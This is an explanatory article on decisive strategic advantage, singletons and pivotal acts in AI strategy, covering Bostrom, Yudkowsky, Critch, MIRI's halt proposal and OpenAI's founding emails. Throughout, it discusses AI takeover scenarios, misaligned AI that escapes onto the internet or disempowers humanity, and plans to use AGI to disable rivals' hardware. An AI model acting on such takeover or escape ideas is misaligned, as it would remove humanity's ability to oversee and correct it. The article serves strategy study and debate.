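# Decisive strategic advantage in the AI plans of labs, writers and governments

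## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the steps of a plan to use one

Some plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that whoever builds it first, whether a company, a country or an alliance, could and should stop everyone else from building it dangerously. The power to do this is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition, which requires the leader to have technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

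A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and the capabilities it requires change over time. The EA Forum topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take far more than the power to destroy. A country with a nuclear arsenal can wreck a rival without gaining control of it or safety from the rival's missiles.

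An actor with such an advantage might form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term covers much more than world government. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that stayed out of sight and enforced a few background rules. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Bostrom saw this as a reason to want a good singleton, but he also warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." No neighbouring state would be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

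### Why the first project might pull away

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even all of humanity combined. Alignment is the technical problem of getting such a system to act on its operators' goals; Bostrom calls it the control problem. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

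Recursive self-improvement would make AI unlike earlier technologies. Human researchers limit how fast a laboratory can improve its product. If an AI product takes over the research, each improvement also speeds up the next one. Chips and electricity would still limit the pace, though the AI might also design better chips. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that a project whose AI takes over the research while it has even a small lead then increases its lead over everyone else.

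Bostrom's version depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, notes for a reading group on his book, lists three speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The next instalment, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), summarises what follows from them. A project gains a decisive advantage if its lead over the next project is big enough. In past technology races the lead ran from a few months to a few years, and for six Cold War technologies Bostrom found leads of between about one month, for human spaceflight, and five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The leader would therefore probably finish a fast takeoff before anyone else had started, while in a slow one several projects would advance together and perhaps none would dominate.

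In the moderate case Bostrom imagined, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", where its own work begins to drive most of its improvement, and three more months to reach full superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind has passed human level but is still three months short of the crossover.

Such a gap could narrow if rivals copy the leader's ideas, employees leak them, or a government seizes the project or breaks it up. Bostrom thought these forces might weaken once the leader was far enough ahead, because laggards could no longer use what they copied and AI workers, unlike human ones, might be perfectly loyal.

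An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's retelling of Bostrom's chapter, recounts the options people discussed at the time. John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell favoured preventive war on the Soviet Union. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency whose penalties no state could veto. Stalin rejected the plan, and the United States did not launch a preventive war.

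Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine would hesitate less than a human government to use a decisive strategic advantage. States rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, human coalitions fear splits in their own ranks, and bombing Soviet cities would have been a grave moral wrong and a huge expense. A machine with a single set of goals might be neither cautious nor divided, and it might find a way to disarm other countries without killing anyone. Only that last point clearly applies to a plan that keeps a human government or company in charge, because its leaders would have cheaper and less deadly weapons but would still be cautious and divided.

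### What six months could be worth

A lead of a few months might matter if AI greatly speeds up research. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by ten, and the leader reaches that point six months before the follower. In those six months, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts an even greater speed-up, in which AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of progress into years or months.

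The calculation assumes that the speed-up is real, but experiments may take as long as they do now, or compute may run short. If AI only doubles the pace of research, six months of work produces what would otherwise take a year.

It also assumes that the follower does not share the speed-up. If both sides get it on the same day, for example because the leader sells access to its models, the gap stays at half a year of ordinary progress. The follower, now working at ten times the old speed, makes that much progress in about 18 days.

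It also assumes that nobody steals the results. A rival that steals a copy of the leader's model closes most of the gap at once and gains the speed-up too, though it still needs enough compute to run the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, at current levels of security, developers cannot prevent theft by states.

If all of this holds, a five-year lead might be enough. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) points out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that Germany as it stood in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. Kokotajlo concludes from cases like these that a power some 30 years ahead of the rest of the world during the industrial era could have conquered it. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would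 give the same superiority.

By that measure, six months at a tenfold speed-up is far too little, since it yields only five of the thirty years of progress required. Kokotajlo's own scenario equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but that requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, three times what the post assumes at the outset. Kokotajlo may mean that the pace has risen further by then. The post's conclusion is modest in any case. Kokotajlo saw a chance of 30 per cent or more that some project could gain a decisive advantage in a world without sudden jumps, and did not claim great confidence in the argument.

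The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the opposing case in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a clever invention still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, though, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise.

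Kokotajlo answers that one project can stay ahead of the rest of the world even if its rivals together discover more. If every project publishes some discoveries and keeps others secret, all of them can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private stock is ahead. Leaks, spies and sales reduce that advantage, but Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to become ten or a hundred times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its bomb still came four years after the American one. The argument about leaks looks like the weakest part of the case, because the Soviets had to build an industry to use what their spies brought home, whereas a stolen AI model works as soon as the thief has the chips to run it.

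*Against racing to AGI* raises a further difficulty. A very advanced system may give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is one capability level behind. If capability rises in small steps, there may be no single decisive step. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this by treating the winner's advantage as a variable, from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all.

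### Four steps

A complete plan to use a decisive advantage against dangerous AI has four steps: gain a lead, turn it into a decisive advantage, stop rivals' dangerous AI, and end the arrangement. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives the usual short version, which omits the last step. In this version, the strategy is to race to build the first self-improving AI, hope that it improves fast enough to far surpass its rivals, and then cripple or destroy them.

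Gaining a lead is the most familiar step of the plan. A project can spend more, hire better people and buy more compute, and a government can slow rivals by withholding chips or secrets.

Turning the lead into a decisive advantage means converting better AI into power over other states. Amadori and colleagues list the means proponents have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences, drone swarms and explosive growth in industrial output. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that such an advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Mateusz is sceptical, and points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its will. Good AI does not automatically give its maker power, either. Grace observes that if a company sells its system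 to everyone, the copies could outproduce humanity while working for thousands of different owners.

The step of stopping rivals involves a claim about what the leader should do. A lead alone doesn't prevent a follower six months behind from building the same dangerous system six months later. If that system escapes control, the harm spreads beyond the people who built it.

The EA Forum's *AI race* describes a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman that shows why a close race makes this more likely. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and a rival with 0.6 takes no precautions, the leader must keep its safety level below 0.3 to win. The chance of disaster therefore exceeds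 70 per cent even if the more careful team wins. The leader could take every precaution and still beat such a rival only if the capability gap were greater than 1.

Bostrom (2017) wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a frontrunner with enough slack could make do for a while with safer, less efficient AI. In that time it might achieve enough global coordination, for instance by forming a singleton, to permanently prevent the launch of more efficient but less desirable AI. Writers on AI safety use the related term "pivotal act" for a single action that ends the danger from other AI projects. Amadori and colleagues describe stopping other projects by military force or the threat of it, but they also describe proponents who would use a winning position to press other countries into a non-proliferation agreement. Kokotajlo suggests that the leader might help the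 United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

Ending the arrangement means deciding who may lift the restrictions, when, and what happens to the leader's power afterwards. Plans can easily omit this step, and it is hard to add later. Bostrom warned in 2005 that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of a "snap coup", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the government that was supposed to command it. If a plan has no ending, the arrangement will most likely last as long as its holders can maintain it.

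Authors often state only some of these steps. Mateusz finds that most advocates of racing recommend reaching powerful AI before rivals do but say little about what the winner would do next.

### Being ahead, dominating, and stopping others

A government can want to be ahead in AI for exports, prestige or ordinary military strength. Mateusz's rough reading of Chinese policy is that there is much talk of leading in AI and using it to expand the country's power, but that this is not the same as seeking world domination. The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model measures part of the difference with a parameter called enmity. It ranges from zero, where a team is as content with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to full enmity, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Two teams that both try hard to come first can be at opposite ends of this scale.

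Someone could plan to prevent dangerous AI everywhere without wanting to rule anyone. On paper, the Baruch Plan was such a plan for nuclear weapons, with an international agency in control and the United States giving up its monopoly. Stalin still saw it as a way for America to dominate, because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been outvoted. A worldwide ban on dangerous AI would meet the same suspicion, with some reason, because it would need an enforcer that could overcome the strongest country that refused to comply. An enforcer that powerful is already close to what Bostrom meant by a singleton.

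## What proponents of a pivotal act originally meant

A small group of AI safety researchers had its own version of the idea that whoever builds advanced AI first should stop everyone else from building it dangerously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called what the first builder should do a "pivotal act". He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at nearly every kind of thinking, to kill everyone by default once people made it capable enough. He wanted to know how the first project able to control an AGI could use it to protect the world from other projects' AGIs.

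The page *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about alignment, defines the term as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". On that timescale, little matters except whether humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence and how the future goes afterwards. In practice, researchers use the term for an event that ensures a good outcome or makes one far more likely.

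### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky labelled the definition "guarded" because he expected people to stretch it. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might prefer to write about robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work, since any competent researcher can finish a paper like that. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each link may be true, but so many other things affect relations between countries that one paper about truck drivers barely changes the outcome.

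He was just as strict about ideas closer to his own field. One example is an AI sealed off so tightly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a machine would help mathematics, which helps alignment research, but the day after someone switched it on, every other AI project would carry on as before. The Arbital page therefore doesn't count it as a pivotal act, though it says MIRI would make the machine a priority if anyone found a clever enough use for it.

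An AI that can scan human brains and run them as software counts as pivotal for Yudkowsky. Its operators might copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each one did more than a year's thinking every hour. The copies might still fail to solve alignment. But they would have almost unlimited time to check their work, whereas the same fifty people at ordinary speed would be racing the rest of the world.

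The page also explains the threshold with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but changes the odds too little to count as pivotal.

Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts includes making some humans far more intelligent than anyone alive and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, don't count. A unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is only a borderline case, so by Yudkowsky's standard even an actor who gained control of the whole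 world might not have performed a pivotal act.

Until November 2021 the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, and the old page listed an AI takeover of the universe alongside acts that would save the world. This caused confusion about how hard pivotal acts tend to be, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, a colleague rewrote the page on 16 November so that a pivotal act is always good. The bad counterpart is now called an "existential catastrophe". Awkwardly, this means nobody can be sure beforehand of carrying out a pivotal act, since a project may intend one, shut down all its rivals, and then do something terrible with the advantage it has gained.

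### The argument, step by step

MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning most fully, in the strategy section of a fundraising post. MIRI started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, identifying what would most likely have to come before each stage.

MIRI argued that nobody knows yet what the best long-run future looks like, and that anyone who hurried to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. People therefore need a long stable period to improve their judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. They can't have one during what MIRI called the acute risk period, when somebody might build a fatal AI at any moment. MIRI concluded that this period has to end before anyone makes irreversible decisions about the future.

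Ending the danger would take a powerful new technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do so, so the first AGI would have to help. A project could use it to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger. The system would not need to run the world or understand everything humans value. MIRI called such a system "minimal aligned AGI". MIRI expected alignment to be very hard, and harder with each added capability, so it wanted developers to build in as few capabilities as possible and leave the harder versions of the alignment problem for the stable period.

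Some readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if keeping a system weak excused careless safety work. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, replied that developers should both over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to the minimum, and that the design should remain safe even if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. It also denied that MIRI was planning to build AGI itself, and explained that the steps in “Strategic Background” described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well.

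The project that carried out such a plan would need a technical lead big enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI also wanted it to have strong secrecy, a detailed understanding of how its system solved problems, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. Trustworthy command meant, among other things, that everyone in charge understood how dangerous alignment was and that non-technical managers could not stop the technical leaders from deleting the code. Commitment to the common good included enough moral humility not to rush ahead with every idea that sounded good. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions. The requirements are sensible, but they all concern the character of the people inside the project and give outsiders no way to hold those people to their intentions.

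### Why a weak AI would not do

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a series of online chats. Yudkowsky thought that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if anyone turned up its intelligence. The first builders would have to use that period to do something that prevented this. Humans apparently couldn't do it without AGI, since otherwise they could do it now.

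In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) similarly estimated that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. On that estimate, a weak and safe AI solves nothing. He compared it to a sponge, which is also very safe but won't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Many people had hoped for what Yudkowsky called a "pivotal weak act", something an AI could do to stop every other AI project while it was still too weak to be dangerous. He argued that no such act exists, because the other developers do not want to stop and are about as capable as the project trying to stop them. If that project can't already work out how to stop them, it needs an AI that can do things its own people can't, and such an AI is no longer weak enough to be safe.

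This is a reasonable explanation of why nobody had found a pivotal weak act, though it doesn't prove that none exists. It depends heavily on the assumption that other developers and their governments will resist. If enough governments wanted a halt, achieving one would take much less power. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility in his list of lethal problems but sets it aside, writing that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would merely postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software came to a severe halt across the whole Earth.

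Ngo, an AI researcher and the more hopeful of the two debaters, suggested a different pivotal act, in which the AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought that systems trained mainly to predict and answer questions might come to understand the world better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than having an AI design tiny machines, because an AI that solves alignment has to think in great detail about writing AI code and about human psychology, the subjects from which a hostile system could learn the most. He also doubted that developers could separate useful abilities from harmful ones, just as an AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not its makers want that.

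If Ngo is right, a leading project could spend its head start on research and might never need to attack anybody.

### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act was to destroy the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train AI. An AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU they find.

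He did not recommend this, because the machines would have to work in a world full of complicated details, and aligning an AI to manage that safely would be needlessly difficult. In the debate with Ngo, he said he had another act in mind for which an AI would be easier to align, but he did not disclose it. He chose the GPU example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and in *AGI Ruin* he called it a mild overestimate of that power. He also used it to test other people's alignment proposals, by asking how a given method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He found that usually either the resulting system couldn't do anything that powerful, or it could and the method no longer made it easy to align.

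His other reason was political. Every act he thought powerful enough was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics will openly consider. Using an example he didn't support let him discuss the problem and still truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he didn't plan to carry out the act.

The disclaimer applies only to the method. He said the act he had in mind was still aggressive enough to fall outside the Overton window. He thought the situation was desperate enough to justify great risks, and wrote that he would accept a pivotal AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

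Another difficulty with the example is that factories can make new GPUs. Unless the tiny machines stay in the air for years, or something else stops the factories, a single strike would only delay the other projects. A pivotal act against chips would therefore need continuing enforcement by the project or its AI, though the word "act" tends to suggest a single event.

### How the idea differs from a bid for supremacy

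The original argument for a pivotal act did not require any particular country to carry it out. MIRI thought that anyone from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI, and its criteria for a suitable project did not include nationality. A plan that mainly aims for America or China to win adds a goal that was not in the original argument.

The act is also limited to one dangerous job, with the system doing as little else as possible, whereas Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is by definition large enough for complete world domination. The difference is smaller in practice, because a machine that can destroy every GPU on Earth against the wishes of their owners, some of whom have nuclear weapons, could probably destroy much more. The main things stopping its operators from ruling the world would be the system's design and their own restraint.

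An act is pivotal only if it removes the danger that other projects pose. A leading project that builds a safe superintelligence and then lets the others continue has not performed a pivotal act, however large its lead.

The purpose of a pivotal act is to buy time for a better solution. MIRI warned against locking in anyone's idea of the good future, and Arbital's preferred way of preventing hostile superintelligences is temporary. But MIRI set no limit on the length of the stable period, and for as long as it lasted somebody would need the power to stop new AI projects. The 2017 strategy does not specify who would hold that power or how they would give it up. It was not intended to establish permanent rule, but it included no mechanism to prevent it.

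### Whether a short delay counts

Users of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, have argued over whether an act that gains only a little time counts as pivotal. Some say it doesn't, and complain that people now apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Arbital sets no minimum for the time gained. In its example, fifty copied researchers get centuries of thinking time but perhaps very little calendar time, and the act is pivotal because it greatly improves their chances, even though they may still fail.

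Participants in the 2021 discussions disagreed about whether launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth would be pivotal if it delayed AI by ten years. One side thought the world would be different afterward but not obviously better. The other pointed out that if AI was otherwise going to kill everyone in six months to two years, ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

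Whether a delay is enough depends on what people would do with it. Six extra years are enough if there is a plan that needs six years and is likely to work. Without such a plan, the danger returns when the six years end. Yudkowsky's own examples mostly avoid this problem because they would hold other projects back for as long as necessary, which is also why they would give so much lasting power to whoever carried them out.

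Shutting down every rival might gain less time than it appears to. One contributor described a case where an AI stops all unauthorised projects, but pressure within the winning group soon forces its leaders to launch a far more powerful system. They have to decide in a hurry what that system should aim for, and a bad choice could be worse than extinction. The contributor called this "internal time pressure". A government that had just beaten its rivals could easily face it too, from generals, investors or an approaching election.

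### Critch's objections

All these arguments rest on the assumption that one project should act alone. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, rejected that assumption in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and in an earlier post the same year. He agreed that humanity was on a dangerous path and needed to change course, but he objected to the idea that a single laboratory should plan to force the change on everyone else.

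He asked readers to imagine running such a laboratory. Its purpose is to use AGI to shut down all competing projects, perhaps by hacking into their systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening them. It has to hire people willing to do these things, who will distrust other institutions and whom other institutions will avoid. As the staff grows, they will start to distrust one another too. The chief executive would have to wonder whether an employee with a private idea of the greater good might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive. Once the powerful system exists, everyone will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

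Competitors would hear of the plan, if only from people who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and would race harder to carry out their own version first. Critch argued that the intention does damage for years before any act takes place, and that people who compare only the results of the acts overlook this damage.

He also thought the usual argument for a pivotal act contained a bad inference. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction if developers did not align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build safe AGI stood by while others continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe one eventually (though he would have written "the world" instead of "the first group"). He didn't think it followed that the first group should attack the others. Well before it has AGI, a leading company will probably have developed other surprising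 capabilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, who can then help bring in regulation.

Critch wanted humanity to have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But he did not want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build those weapons.

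Critch's alternative was a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and installed different parts of it, each in its own jurisdiction. Critch thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and more practical because it would alarm fewer people. He admitted that the coordination would be very difficult and did not predict that humanity would manage it.

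### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that Critch's proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Another reader suspected that the emitters would amount to missiles with special warheads, so a false alarm would mean firing one, possibly into China or Russia.

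These are good objections to the immune system, but there is still a difference between an act and a process. If most governments have agreed to inspections, only the few that refuse have to fear force, and they know the terms in advance. A company that secretly prepares to destroy everyone's hardware threatens every government at once. Yudkowsky's questions do show that cooperation doesn't remove the need for coercion.

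Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts taboo. He argued that if humanity turned out to need one, people would do better having discussed it openly for years than rushing into it at the last minute. He also distinguished between making a project safer and making the world safer. A careful AI project that gives up any thought of a pivotal act becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may leave the world more exposed to disasters that other projects cause. He compared this to American regulators blocking Covid tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but greatly increased the harm from the disease. Bensinger also suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which AGI could create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers. They would monitor AI progress everywhere and intervene locally before anything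 dangerous happened, without destroying property on a massive scale.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thought the concept narrowed people's imagination. He argued that people looking for one dramatic act overlook modest measures that might together be enough, such as one with a good chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Engineers keep nuclear power plants safe this way, through many layers of protection and only rarely a heroic rescue. He put the chance that the solution would be a deliberately planned pivotal act at about 2 to 5 per cent. Bensinger compared a pivotal act to the specific key that opens a specific lock, and replied that we can learn little from how rare such acts have been because AGI has no real precedent.

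The two sides disagree less about principle than about how soon after the first AGI somebody will build a fatal one, and whether governments can be persuaded to agree before then. Bensinger expected the world to end within a few years of the first AGI if nobody intervened, which leaves little time for a process that begins only when AGI exists. Critch expected companies to have convincing evidence to show before then. If he was right, a laboratory that prepared to act alone would frighten its rivals unnecessarily.

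### From a pivotal act to an international halt

MIRI has since turned its attention to governments. Its hopes for technical work had already faded by late 2021. In its summary of that year's conversations, MIRI reported Yudkowsky's view that the world needed something like a "miracle", and that no particular miracle was likely enough to be worth concentrating on. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research while it re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

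After OpenAI released ChatGPT, policymakers began to talk about the risk of extinction. This gave MIRI a glimmer of hope that governments might pass meaningful regulation, or that humanity might take on a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. Its goal was still the one it had stated in 2017, but governments would now pursue it instead of a single well-run AI project. The worldwide halt that Yudkowsky had mentioned in passing in 2022 became the main plan.

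Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worked this out in detail in May of that year. They belong to MIRI's technical governance team and wrote for the team, not for MIRI as a whole. They compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. They then use them to impose a global moratorium, which could last for decades.
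- In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses the resulting decisive strategic advantage to stop all competing projects. It might also force other countries into an international order under American leadership.
- "Light-Touch" continues the present arrangement, in which private companies lead and governments mostly leave them alone.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to interfere with it, much as in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

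They rate each scenario on four dangers, including loss of control (AI systems disempower humanity) and bad lock-in (a lasting harmful order, such as a global dictatorship).

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Middle |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Middle | Middle |
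| Threat of Sabotage | Middle | Low | High | Middle |

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who already favour a halt, and they follow mostly from how the scenarios are described. For instance, the low risk of war under a halt assumes that the major powers have agreed to it. Enforcing a moratorium against a nuclear power that refused could be as dangerous as anything in the other rows. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to bring about and is not a complete strategy, because it leaves open how AI development would eventually resume.

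Their case against the national project does not depend on the table. They list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. The American lead may be too small. Dangerous capabilities may spread to terrorists or hostile states. Rivals may go to war or sabotage the work. Chips or algorithms may hit a limit. The AI may be misaligned. The project may be unable to turn superior AI into a decisive advantage, for example because no invention can stop a nuclear-armed country from striking back. Finally, the people in charge may use the AI to seize power, or may find the measures needed to secure the world too invasive to carry out. Any one of these would defeat the project. For example, if the project had a 90 per cent chance of getting past each of the seven, and the chances were independent, it would still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

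Barnett and Scher call the strategy reckless and do not endorse it, but they discuss it at length because they think the American government may well attempt it. Some of their suggestions for making it less dangerous come from earlier thinking about pivotal acts. They ask whether a project could aim at one specific strategic capability instead of building superintelligence first and choosing the weapons later, since it could then keep its AI less intelligent. They also ask how little interference in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

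If a national project does begin, they would prefer that it change its purpose. A government that had gathered all its AI developers into one programme would have fewer of them to stop, and it could have the programme work on technology for enforcing a halt. But it would have to persuade rival countries to stop at the same time, and the people running the project might have to give up the power it had brought them.

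## What AI labs said about being first, from their founding to 2024

The companies building advanced AI never publicly adopted the pivotal act as a goal, and Critch remarked in 2022 that the successful labs were not the ones that advocated it. But the companies' founders thought a lot about who would reach AGI first. Their writing between 2015 and 2024 ranged from fear that a rival would get there first to a promise to help a rival do so.

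### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It was among the first companies to aim openly at AGI. Hassabis has since spoken in favour of an international collaboration, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, for the last steps to AGI. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Elon Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was by then backing OpenAI, a competitor, so his email is better evidence of why OpenAI existed than of what DeepMind intended.

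OpenAI began as an attempt to develop AI before Google did. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December, Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.

The nonprofit soon needed more money than donors were likely to give. OpenAI, in its own selection of the founders' emails, says this became clear in early 2017, when an AI that played the video game Dota turned out to need far more compute than the team had imagined. That July, Sutskever thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

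The founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, but fought over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive as well as a major shareholder. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman warned him by email that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They wrote that Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. In the same email, which also appears in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*, they said OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create one. Musk called this the final straw and told them to do something on their own or carry on as a nonprofit. He left the board in February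 2018.

OpenAI's founders feared that AGI could make someone a dictator, so they evidently assumed that whoever controlled it would control much more than a better product. That assumption comes close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The founders took this power for granted and argued about shares, votes and titles. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure in which no one person could seize control, which would guard against the abuse of a lead within OpenAI but do nothing about a lead held by DeepMind.

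The emails were also written during a dispute, and the two sides in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman chose which ones to publicise. They are better evidence of what the founders accused one another of than of what any of them wanted.

### A promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

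Whereas a plan built on a decisive advantage has the leader stop the followers, this clause has a follower stop its own project and make its people and knowledge available to the leader. That removes one competing project without hacking or threats, and it may widen the leader's margin over the remaining projects.

The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how much a promise to withdraw could help. Suppose again that the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its careless rival 0.6. If the rival withdraws and the next one has 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level to just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from over 70 per cent to a little over 30. If the next rival also has 0.6, the withdrawal achieves nothing. One company's promise therefore helps most when there are only two serious competitors, and the field was closer to that in 2018 than it is now.

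OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed. Rivals keep their progress secret, and a company with investors could easily conclude that the other project was not careful enough. The clause also doesn't help if the leading project is reckless. For that case the Charter has only a separate principle, that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI thus committed both to trying to lead and to giving way to a value-aligned rival. It said that if it won, it would use its influence for the benefit of all and avoid unduly concentrating power, but it did not explain what it would do about projects still behind it.

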